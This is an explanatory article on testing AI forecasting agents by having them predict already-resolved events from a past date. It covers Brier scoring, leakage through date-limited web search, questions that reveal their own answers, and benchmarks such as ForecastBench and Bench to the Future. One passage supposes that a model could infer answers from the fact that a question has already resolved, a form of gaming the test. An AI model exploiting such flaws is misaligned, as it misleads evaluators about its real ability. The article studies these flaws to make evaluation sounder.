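# Timestamped world-modelling tasks: testing and training AI agents to predict outcomes from a past date

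## Forecasting from a past date: the task and its scores

In a timestamped world-modelling task, an AI system predicts something that has already happened, using only what was public before a chosen date. The researcher picks the date, poses a question that was still open then, and compares the answer with the recorded outcome. Forecasters call this pastcasting or backtesting. Its main advantage is speed, because researchers can score a prediction in seconds instead of waiting for the event to happen. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Increasingly, they are agents, meaning language models that take many steps and use tools such as a search engine.

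### The task

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) defines a question as a yes-or-no statement with a resolution rule, which fixes in advance the source that will settle it. The outcome *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system returns a probability *p* that *y* = 1, using only information published before the forecast date *t*₀. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) equivalently defines the forecast as the conditional probability that the event holds on the resolution date, given the data up to the forecast date.

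A question from Wang and colleagues serves as a running example. Forecasting from 1 July 2026, an agent must predict whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. A 13 August release from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, resolves the question.

The second quarter ended on 30 June, so every purchase and pay cheque counted in the estimate came before the forecast date. The question was still open on that date because nobody had published the estimate. The cutoff applies to when information was published, not when the event occurred. A forecaster can therefore use a forecast about August published in June, but not an article about May published in late July.

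A forecaster on 1 July could read the ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), published the day before, which gave 13 August as the date of the next release. First-quarter growth was unrevised at 0.6%, according to AJ Bell's *UK economy grows 0.6% in first quarter as expected* (2026). The April figure had been public since 12 June. Caithness Business's *UK GDP* (2026) reported that output fell 0.1% that month but grew 0.7% over the three months to April. The June figure was not published until 13 August, when the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) also put second-quarter growth at 0.4%, so the question resolved No.

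The words "first estimate" matter because the ONS revises its figures for years. Since 2000, the average gap between first and final estimates, in either direction, has been 0.27 percentage points, which is more than the difference between 0.4% and 0.6%. A question that asked only about "UK growth in the second quarter" could have one answer in August 2026 and another in 2029.

### Scoring a probability

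Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 that growth would exceed 0.6% would have scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, because growth did not exceed 0.6%. If it had, the forecast would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

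Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 0.9, to look more decisive, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes *b* and says *f* expects a score of *b*(1 − *b*) + (*f* − *b*)². The first term is the uncertainty in the question, which doesn't depend on the stated forecast. The second is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when *f* = *b*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

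Plausible alternative scores don't give forecasters a reason to report the exact probability they believe. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect to score 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 0.5, treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

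Foreseeing rare events has little effect on the average Brier score, though it is arguably the more valuable skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing special about the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, and looks better. A Brier score also means little without its question set, since 0.10 may be excellent on one set and poor on another.

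Many recent papers report a rescaled version, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100; the honest forecaster's expected Brier score of 0.21 corresponds to about 54. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) introduced the index and described it as strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that the square root breaks this property, since the index for a single question depends only on the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the Institute published a correction. The error does not affect rankings, because the index puts systems in the same order as their average Brier scores.

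Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort forecasts into bins by probability, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of yes outcomes, and average the gaps. This requires a large set of questions, so calibration can't be judged from a single question about UK growth.

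Good calibration does not require much insight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a forecaster asked about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cardinals are more likely to be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite being far more useful. The informed forecaster does get the better Brier score here, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099, which is a reason to report both measures.

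### What the predictions are meant to test

"World modelling" here means having an internal picture of how things work, which is tested by its predictions. For the growth question, that picture might include how much a weak April lowers growth for the quarter, or how often growth slows after a strong first quarter. Wang and colleagues describe forecasting as integrating incomplete and often conflicting evidence, inferring the causes at work, and committing to a number. None of the documents contains the answer, so searching them is not enough.

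However, good scores are weaker evidence of a good world model than the name "world-modelling" suggests. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a crowd forecast. Paleka and colleagues note that a model may find that price in its training data or search results, so it can score well by copying. A system can also get many questions right through one lucky guess. For example, if political and economic questions about 2025 are posed in September 2024, many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A system that assumes one winner has a decent chance of beating one that accounts for the uncertainty on dozens of questions at once. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing at several forecast dates, so that no single event decides the result.

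### Live tests and past dates

A live benchmark tests models on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so there is no outcome to leak. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard but say it is impractical for comparing models quickly, because the questions can take months or years to resolve.

A live forecasting test is also hard to repeat. A model released in December cannot be given July's test under July's conditions, so it answers different questions. In Murphy's analysis, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores. Live leaderboards therefore have to adjust scores statistically for question difficulty before comparing systems that entered at different times.

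Pastcasting gives a score immediately, and researchers can test two models a year apart on the same questions and documents. The forecast date must fall after both models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which their training data contains little or nothing. A question set therefore becomes unsuitable for newer models trained on text from after its forecast date.

The drawback of forecasting from a past date is leakage, meaning information from after that date that reaches the system. A search that should stop at the forecast date can return a page that somebody updated later. The model may have already read about the outcome in its training data. The question can also give the answer away through its wording, or through the mere fact that it has already resolved.

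### From Autocast to ForecastBench

The modern form of the task dates from Autocast, which Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. They collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and paired them with more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. A model could retrieve only articles published before the question closed or resolved, which they called "retrodiction". The best model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, and read ten retrieved articles per question. It got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants and 50% for guessing.

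Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the stored corpus with date-limited news search in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their system wrote its own search queries, fetched articles published up to a "retrieval date" that stood in for the forecast date, summarised the relevant ones and averaged several forecasts. All 914 test questions opened after 1 June 2023, which was later than the models' knowledge cutoffs.

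Halawi and colleagues gave each question up to five retrieval dates, spaced between its opening and its scheduled closing date. Spacing them between the opening and the actual resolution date would have given a hint of the answer, because a question of the form "will X happen by December?" resolves early only if X happens.

Their system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Of the fourteen models tested without tools, the best, GPT-4-1106-Preview, scored 0.208, and most did about as well as answering 0.5 every time, or worse. On questions where the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 0.3 and 0.7, the system and the crowd scored about the same, at 0.238 and 0.240.

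Within months, newer models had knowledge cutoffs later than those test questions. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) took this as a reason to abandon fixed question sets. They added that stated cutoffs are only estimates and that developers have a financial stake in benchmark results. Their live alternative releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, some from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and others generated by template from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The database questions ask for forecasts for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. Teams have 24 hours to answer each set of questions.

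Even this design still has to wait for real outcomes. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Paleka and colleagues object that a system can do very well on that measure by looking up the crowd's forecast and repeating it. This objection no longer applies once the question resolves, because ForecastBench then scores the forecast against the real outcome.

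In the first round, superforecasters, people with a long record of success in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat every model. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. Models seem to have caught up sooner than that. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

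Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the comparison because the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but its point is sound, and the institute lists the same caveat.

Newer evidence from the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. But four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

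Claims of parity that rest on past questions have drawn more skepticism. A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, just ahead of the superforecaster median of 0.111. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* rated the AIA work the most careful of its kind but did not treat the result as settled. Information from after the forecast date had affected 1.65% of the system's search results, and even a small leak could matter when the margin was only 0.003. The accompanying live test covered only 64 markets, too few to show a difference between the system and the market consensus.

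## Date-limited web search: how later information gets in

Researchers who test forecasting agents on past questions usually let them search today's web with a date limit on the results. On Google, adding "before:" and a date to the query sets this limit. The limit applies to the date the search engine has on record for a page, but an agent that opens the page gets today's version, including anything the publisher has added since that date.

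People in the field had suspected this weakness for some time. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), FutureSearch, which disclosed that it builds AI forecasters itself, called Google's date range unreliable and warned that leakage in tests on past questions is "extremely hard to stamp out". Such warnings rested on a few hand-picked examples until El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, counted the leaks.

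### The audit

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 Metaculus questions that resolved from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They downloaded 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, roughly 100 per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

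A model then graded every page from 0 to 4 by how much its later information revealed about the answer. The grading instructions illustrate the scale with an invented question, dated January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024. The last two columns of the table below show the share of real questions with at least one page at a given grade or higher.

| Grade | What the later information provides | Treaty example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
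|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | A "Copyright 2024" notice | – | – |
| 1 | Something on the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A vague hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | The official register shows that X ratified and that Y is not eligible | 41.0% | 54.8% |

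Only about a third of individual pages contained anything from after the forecast date (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo), and much of that was harmless. The figures by question are higher because one bad page in a hundred is enough to count the question. Counting this way makes sense because an agent needs to find the answer only once, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages, 63% of questions with 100 clean pages each would have at least one false alarm.

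The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. To check it, two people graded 134 of the pages. Its grades matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as one grade. It found 18 of the 21 pages that people had marked as revealing the answer. It also gave the top grade to five pages that people had graded 3, which still indicates a serious leak. The 71% and 81% figures are slightly less reliable. People had given lower grades, mostly 2, to seven of the 46 pages that the model graded 3 or 4, and the model missed eight pages that people had graded 3 or 4. On very long pages, the model read only selected passages, so it may have missed leaks in the rest.

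### How later information reaches an old page

Many leaks come from pages that their publishers keep updating. A Metaculus question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's date filter returned a missile-tracking database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. The database passed the filter because it first appeared in 2017, but by the time of the audit it listed launches through 2023. Wikipedia has the same problem. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi's rating with a date limit of July 2024, and the reply included a milestone he reached in December 2024.

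The material around a page's main text can include information from after the forecast date, even when the text itself doesn't. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article with no later information in its text, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a December 2023 launch that settled the question. Live data feeds can also introduce later information. When Alur and colleagues asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, they got a July 2025 price from a stock widget on the page.

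A page can also reveal the answer by omission. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a detailed CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was No. The page's web address dates it to June 2025, so a 2021 filter should have excluded it. The grading rules cap this kind of evidence at 3 because an omission might be an oversight.

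The date printed on a page can be wrong, so checking it is not a reliable safeguard. For a 2021 question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, although its text included Finland's joining in 2023.

### Why older forecast dates leak more

An older forecast date gives publishers more time to edit a page or surround it with new material. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained later information for questions opened in 2021 and 46.5% for those opened in 2022. The share fell to 34.5% for 2023 but was still 26.6% for 2025 questions, which had opened at most about a year before the audit (the set had no questions from 2024). DuckDuckGo's figures followed the same pattern. The mix of questions also changed from year to year, which might account for some of the difference.

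Later edits to web pages undermine comparisons between models released a year apart. If both models search the live web, the later one searches pages with an extra year of edits, so it may score better only because the test has become easier.

### What leaks do to a score

El Lahib and colleagues next measured how much the leaks help a forecaster. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, and had that model forecast each one several times with different sets of the Google pages.

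| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Grade 0 (clean) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Without leaks, the model's score barely beat the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. This was because of some confident misses, since half its forecasts were within 0.30 of the outcome (the square root of the median score, 0.090). With strongly leaking pages, half were within 0.12. The model did slightly worse with only the pages that stated the answer than with grade 3 pages added. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages stopped it from relying on a single misread snippet, but with 93 questions and no margin of error, the gap could be due to chance.

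The fall from 0.242 to 0.108 is larger than leaks would cause in an ordinary test. The researchers used only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, which made up just 41% of the full Google set. They also gave the model the leaking pages without the seventy or so clean ones that would normally accompany them. If leaks helped this much on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average score would improve by about 0.05. This crude estimate is still larger than the 0.03 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the human crowd.

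Using one model as both judge and forecaster is also a problem, as the paper acknowledges. If gpt-oss-120b misreads a page the same way in both roles, the two sets of results will agree because of that shared error. The judge also saw the correct answer while grading, so it could have given a high grade to an old article that merely predicted the right outcome. A forecaster that reads only correct predictions will do well even without a leak. This probably explains little of the improvement, because people agreed with most of the judge's top grades.

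The few leaks in Alur and colleagues' own system, AIA Forecaster, which normally runs on OpenAI's o3, had a much smaller effect. Removing every forecast that their leak detector flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This check is imperfect, because the detector missed 9 of 25 real leaks in a hand-checked sample.

But when they put gpt-oss-120b into the same system, it scored 0.108 on a set of prediction-market questions, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.120 and o3 at 0.124. They then found leaks in 17% of its search queries, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the result as a "mirage". So leakage can change which model ranks first, as well as making scores look better than they should.

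A third search engine, Brave, also lets later information through its date filter. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had a language model check 2,272 results that had passed the filter for a forecast date in October 2025, and it flagged 341 of them (15%) as containing later information. Screening each result with another model cut this to 21 of the 1,377 results that the agent saw, but 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web still had at least one flagged result.

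A single article published after the forecast date can change a forecast. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, gives the example of a question about the first leader to depart by the end of 2025, with a forecast date in June. Gemini 3.1 Pro put the probability at 92% when its search returned an article from September, and at 0% when that article was removed.

Search can help even without leaks, although the El Lahib test might suggest otherwise. In Alur and colleagues' live test on 64 markets, search improved their system's score from 0.361 to 0.100. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a frozen archive of Reddit posts, and search improved the scores of eight models out of nine. However, *Hindcast* used only questions for which the archive held strong evidence and set the forecast date one day before each market closed, whereas El Lahib and colleagues' model forecast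 from the day a question opened.

Removing leaking pages also removes legitimate evidence. The missile database would have been an excellent source in November 2021, but a filter that rejects it for listing the 2023 launches also discards its record of earlier ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is. An article that pointed to the wrong outcome might have misled someone at the time, but if its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes it and the model never sees the misleading version. A frozen copy of the original page avoids both problems.

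### Search rankings shaped by later events

Even if the pages are frozen, a search limited to 2021 still uses today's ranking system, which reflects what people have since found important. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "October 7" with results limited to before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked prominently, although the date had no special association with that conflict until Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. For comparison, they searched for "June 18" with the same limit and got results that were mostly about the date itself and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815.

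Other searches gave similar results. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 favoured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 put a fan-forum discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14, among the top five results. Paleka and colleagues present these as strong hints rather than proof, since nobody can rerun the searches on the 2021 version of Google. They also chose the examples by hand, so there is no estimate of how often later information affects search results or how much it improves forecasts.

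Search rankings could still help an agent by reflecting later information, though. Suppose that in June 2026 one analyst predicted UK second-quarter growth of 0.4% and another predicted 0.8%. Once the ONS published 0.4%, people had more reason to link to the first article. A search engine that favours well-linked pages would rank it higher, and an agent forecasting from 1 July would read the correct prediction first, even though neither article had changed.

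Filters can't catch this, because there is no later text to find. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with a language model trained before the later events, though they acknowledge that either might make the search much worse.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Some questions reveal their answers even without a search. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question that could have been asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? If a researcher uses it in 2025 to test a model whose training data stops in 2021, the model can work out the answer as follows.

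1. The Queen was born in April 1926, so nobody can confirm a Yes before April 2026.
2. Anybody can confirm a No from the day she dies.
3. The researcher is testing the model in 2025 and already has an answer to grade against.
4. The answer must be No.

Suppose a sensible forecaster in 2021 would have given her a 40% chance of reaching 100 and a 30% chance of dying before the test. The question can be in the test only if she has died by then, in which case the answer is No. Learning that the question has resolved therefore lowers the probability of Yes from 40% to zero. After April 2026 the problem disappears, because the question could then be in the test with either answer, and the probability of Yes is 40% again.

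Real benchmarks contain such questions. Halawi and colleagues' test set included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could resolve by early 2024 only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues count at least 3.8% of that set as having resolved early, even though its creators were careful to choose retrieval dates that didn't give the same kind of hint. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of questions were trivial for this reason. Test designers can avoid the problem by using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but this leaves fewer questions. A model can exploit the flaw only if it realises that the question has already resolved, and Paleka and colleagues do not show that any model did so.

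Detailed questions that researchers generate from news articles also hint at their own answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that in advance, so the detail suggests that the answer is Yes.

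To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset and gave it no documents. It reached up to 80% accuracy on later multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people had written before the events, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%, where guessing gets 50%. DeBERTa had no information about the events, so it must have used patterns in how the questions were written.

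The selection also leaves out questions about things that later drop out of the news. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little press afterwards, so a question generator working from the news is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue that autumn. Someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster that question in 2024, and the right answer would have been zero.

### From a benchmark to real forecasting

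Even a test with no leaks may be a poor measure of general forecasting skill, because the questions tend to be narrow. In an early ForecastBench pool of 6,402 questions, half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates, such as whether a country will have more events of some type over 30 days than its recent average. Half of the questions from the prediction market Polymarket were about sport. Skill at such questions may not transfer to, say, forecasting the effects of a new law.

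Past questions also tend to be short-term, because they have to fall between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present. That window has been shrinking as developers train on more recent text. A model that predicts events well a month ahead may not predict them well five years ahead.

A forecaster may also top a benchmark because of one lucky guess, as with the US election. Paleka and colleagues give a simpler example with coins. A hidden toss decides whether every coin in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for each coin and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says two-thirds expects 0.22 if the coins favour heads and 0.33 if they favour tails, which averages to a worse 0.28. But with enough coins, and with some gamblers always saying two-thirds and others always saying one-third, a gambler almost always wins, with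 a better score than it can expect next time.

Paleka and colleagues admit they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published result. A flaw that helps every model equally would not change the rankings, but leaks can help some models more than others, as when gpt-oss-120b falsely appeared to lead in Alur and colleagues' test. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing the final version of a system by having it bet on live prediction markets and reporting whether it makes money.

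## Bench to the Future: research on a frozen copy of the web

Saving pages before anyone knows the outcome avoids the later edits that El Lahib and colleagues found in date-limited search. FutureSearch, which criticised Google's date range in 2024, has done this since 2025 in a benchmark called Bench to the Future (BTF). In BTF, agents search thousands of saved pages about each question, much as they would search the live web.

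### Writing the questions and saving the pages

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch wrote the questions for the second edition. The researchers began with 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles. An agent with web access read each text and proposed up to seven questions, for a total of 14,073, and another agent gave each question precise resolution rules. Further agents rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and how easily an agent could resolve them. The researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. They finished on 2 October 2025, and the questions were about events between 15 October and the end of the year, so the wording could not depend on the outcomes.

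In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent handled the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand and found two wrong answers and two answers to questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate from this sample at about 5%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Wrong answers hurt confident forecasters most. A forecast of 0.95 for an event that happened should score 0.0025, but it scores 0.90 if the record says the event didn't happen. FutureSearch later dropped 82 questions that were ambiguous, badly timed or at risk of a wrong answer, so the final set probably has fewer errors.

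While a question is still open, FutureSearch's research agents collect everything they can find about it, including news, government filings, datasets and analysts' reports. According to the company's *Backtesting with LLMs*, they usually collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. The benchmark's second edition has about 16.2 million saved documents, of which 8.7 million are unique.

Agents reach these pages through a tool called RetroSearch, which handles each search as follows.

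1. It sends the query to Serper, a service that returns live Google results.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result in its own database and other archives.
3. It drops any page that has no saved copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the saved text, replacing Google's own.
5. The agent gets the remaining results in Google's usual format.

Each question also has its own cutoff date. The server enforces this date, so the agent can't get a later document whatever it types.

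### One forecast, from question to score

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second edition and included full records of two forecasts. One question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A strike that began before 15 October would not count. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had ten rounds to search and read.

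Its first searches showed that the union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. After reading Nigerian news reports, the agent concluded that the strike had already lasted a week and that the answer was Yes. Two turns later it noticed that the strike had started two days too early to count, so it searched for what might come next. It found a threat from the union's president that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back", and a report that the union would meet again before acting. It also read that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The newest reports it found dated from about 21 October, and it settled on a forecast of 72%.

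The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the question resolved No. The agent's Brier score was 0.72² = 0.52. FutureSearch's forecasting system had put the probability at 30%, partly because the union usually gives the government a few weeks' grace after a warning strike, and it scored 0.09.

Liptay and colleagues think the agent mistook a bargaining threat for a commitment. It had noted the planned meeting during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. In the other published case, the agent gave a Brazilian recycling and waste-reduction bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. Its 17 searches were mostly about bill numbers and procedure. None were about the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to hurry. The bill passed twelve days before the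 summit opened.

A 72% forecast can be reasonable even if the answer turns out to be No. Human experts reviewed 130 of the agent's weakest forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in only 24. Hindsight may have inflated even that number, because the researchers used the outcomes to choose which forecasts to review.

### Three editions

Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition, which had 299 questions, in *Bench to the Future*. They reported that forecasts made from the saved pages gave results comparable to those made from the live web before the questions resolved. FutureSearch has since said that the two methods also rank systems similarly. Without such a check, a high score might only show that an agent copes well with an unusual search tool.

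Liptay and colleagues also cite the second edition (BTF-2) as support, because agents using its saved pages beat earlier ones that had the live web. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.131 with the saved pages, is a newer model than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.138 with live research. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 when given the same live research.

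BTF-2 came out in April 2026 with 1,417 questions, which Liptay and colleagues describe as harder and less correlated with one another than those in the first set. According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of them resolved Yes. Answering 27.3% every time would therefore score about 0.20, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

The researchers used BTF-2 to separate skill at finding evidence from skill at judging it. In one test, four models did their own research with RetroSearch. In the other, they could not search and all got the same research summaries, which an earlier agent had gathered from the live web in October 2025.

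| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 led when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when both read the same summaries. Opus's advantage therefore seems to come from finding better evidence. The comparison of how well they judge the same evidence is less certain, because it depends on the prompt. A longer prompt that included forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, a change as large as its lead over Opus.

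Liptay and colleagues also split each Brier score into the uncertainty in the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No, which they call refinement. For Opus 4.6 with its own research, this gives 0.199 + 0.005 − 0.073 = 0.131. Grok had the smallest calibration penalty of the four models, 0.003, but its refinement was only 0.039, so its forecasts were well calibrated but not very informative.

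FutureSearch's system scored 0.119 on the 1,367 questions where every agent's run worked, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6. The system combines several techniques, such as averaging repeated runs, using forecasts on related questions and correcting for past miscalibration. Much of the gain may come from averaging alone, since the plain average of the four models' forecasts scored 0.125.

BTF-2 soon became unsuitable for the newest models because Claude Opus 4.7, with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, seemed to have information from after the forecast dates. By the summer of 2026 FutureSearch had a third edition, BTF-3, which it describes in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*. BTF-3 had 1,907 questions, of which 1,515 were yes-or-no and 392 had numerical answers.

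The agent answers a numeric question by assigning probabilities to the possible values. FutureSearch grades the forecast with a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numbers. A forecast of UK growth, for example, implies a probability that growth will be at most 0.2%, at most 0.4% and so on. The score averages the squared errors across these thresholds, so a forecast that is slightly off is penalized less than one that is far off. FutureSearch then pools the scores for both kinds of question, weighting each numeric question three times as heavily as a yes-or-no question.

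By November 2026, BTF-3 had grown to 2,386 questions. FutureSearch's system led with a pooled score of 0.116, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 0.120, Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.135. The Claude models ran at a very high reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra at a low one, so the ranking does not compare the models under equal conditions.

Opus 5 also has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, while the forecast dates fall in late April and May. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had learned the outcomes in training. When asked for the results of five events from May 2026, such as who won the Eurovision Song Contest, it got none right. Its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models. These checks make it unlikely that memorized outcomes explain its score. They can't rule out that training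 on the spring's news helped it search more precisely, a possibility FutureSearch acknowledges.

### How many questions a comparison needs

On the 1,907-question version, FutureSearch's system led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 across the 1,810 questions both had answered, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. FutureSearch uses a paired comparison, which averages the differences between the two systems' scores on each question.

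Pairing helps because some questions are hard for every system. On the November leaderboard, the 95% intervals for FutureSearch's system (0.109 to 0.123) and Opus 5 (0.113 to 0.128) overlap heavily, but most of that spread comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, which both systems share. The paired difference of 0.005 is statistically significant. If the systems were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

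When two systems answer the same questions, and their scores each have variance σ² across questions and correlate at ρ, the difference between their scores has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If they answered different questions, ρ would be zero and the variance would be 2σ². In one of FutureSearch's comparisons ρ was 0.91, so pairing cut the variance to 9% of the unpaired value. An unpaired test would have needed about eleven times as many questions to be equally precise.

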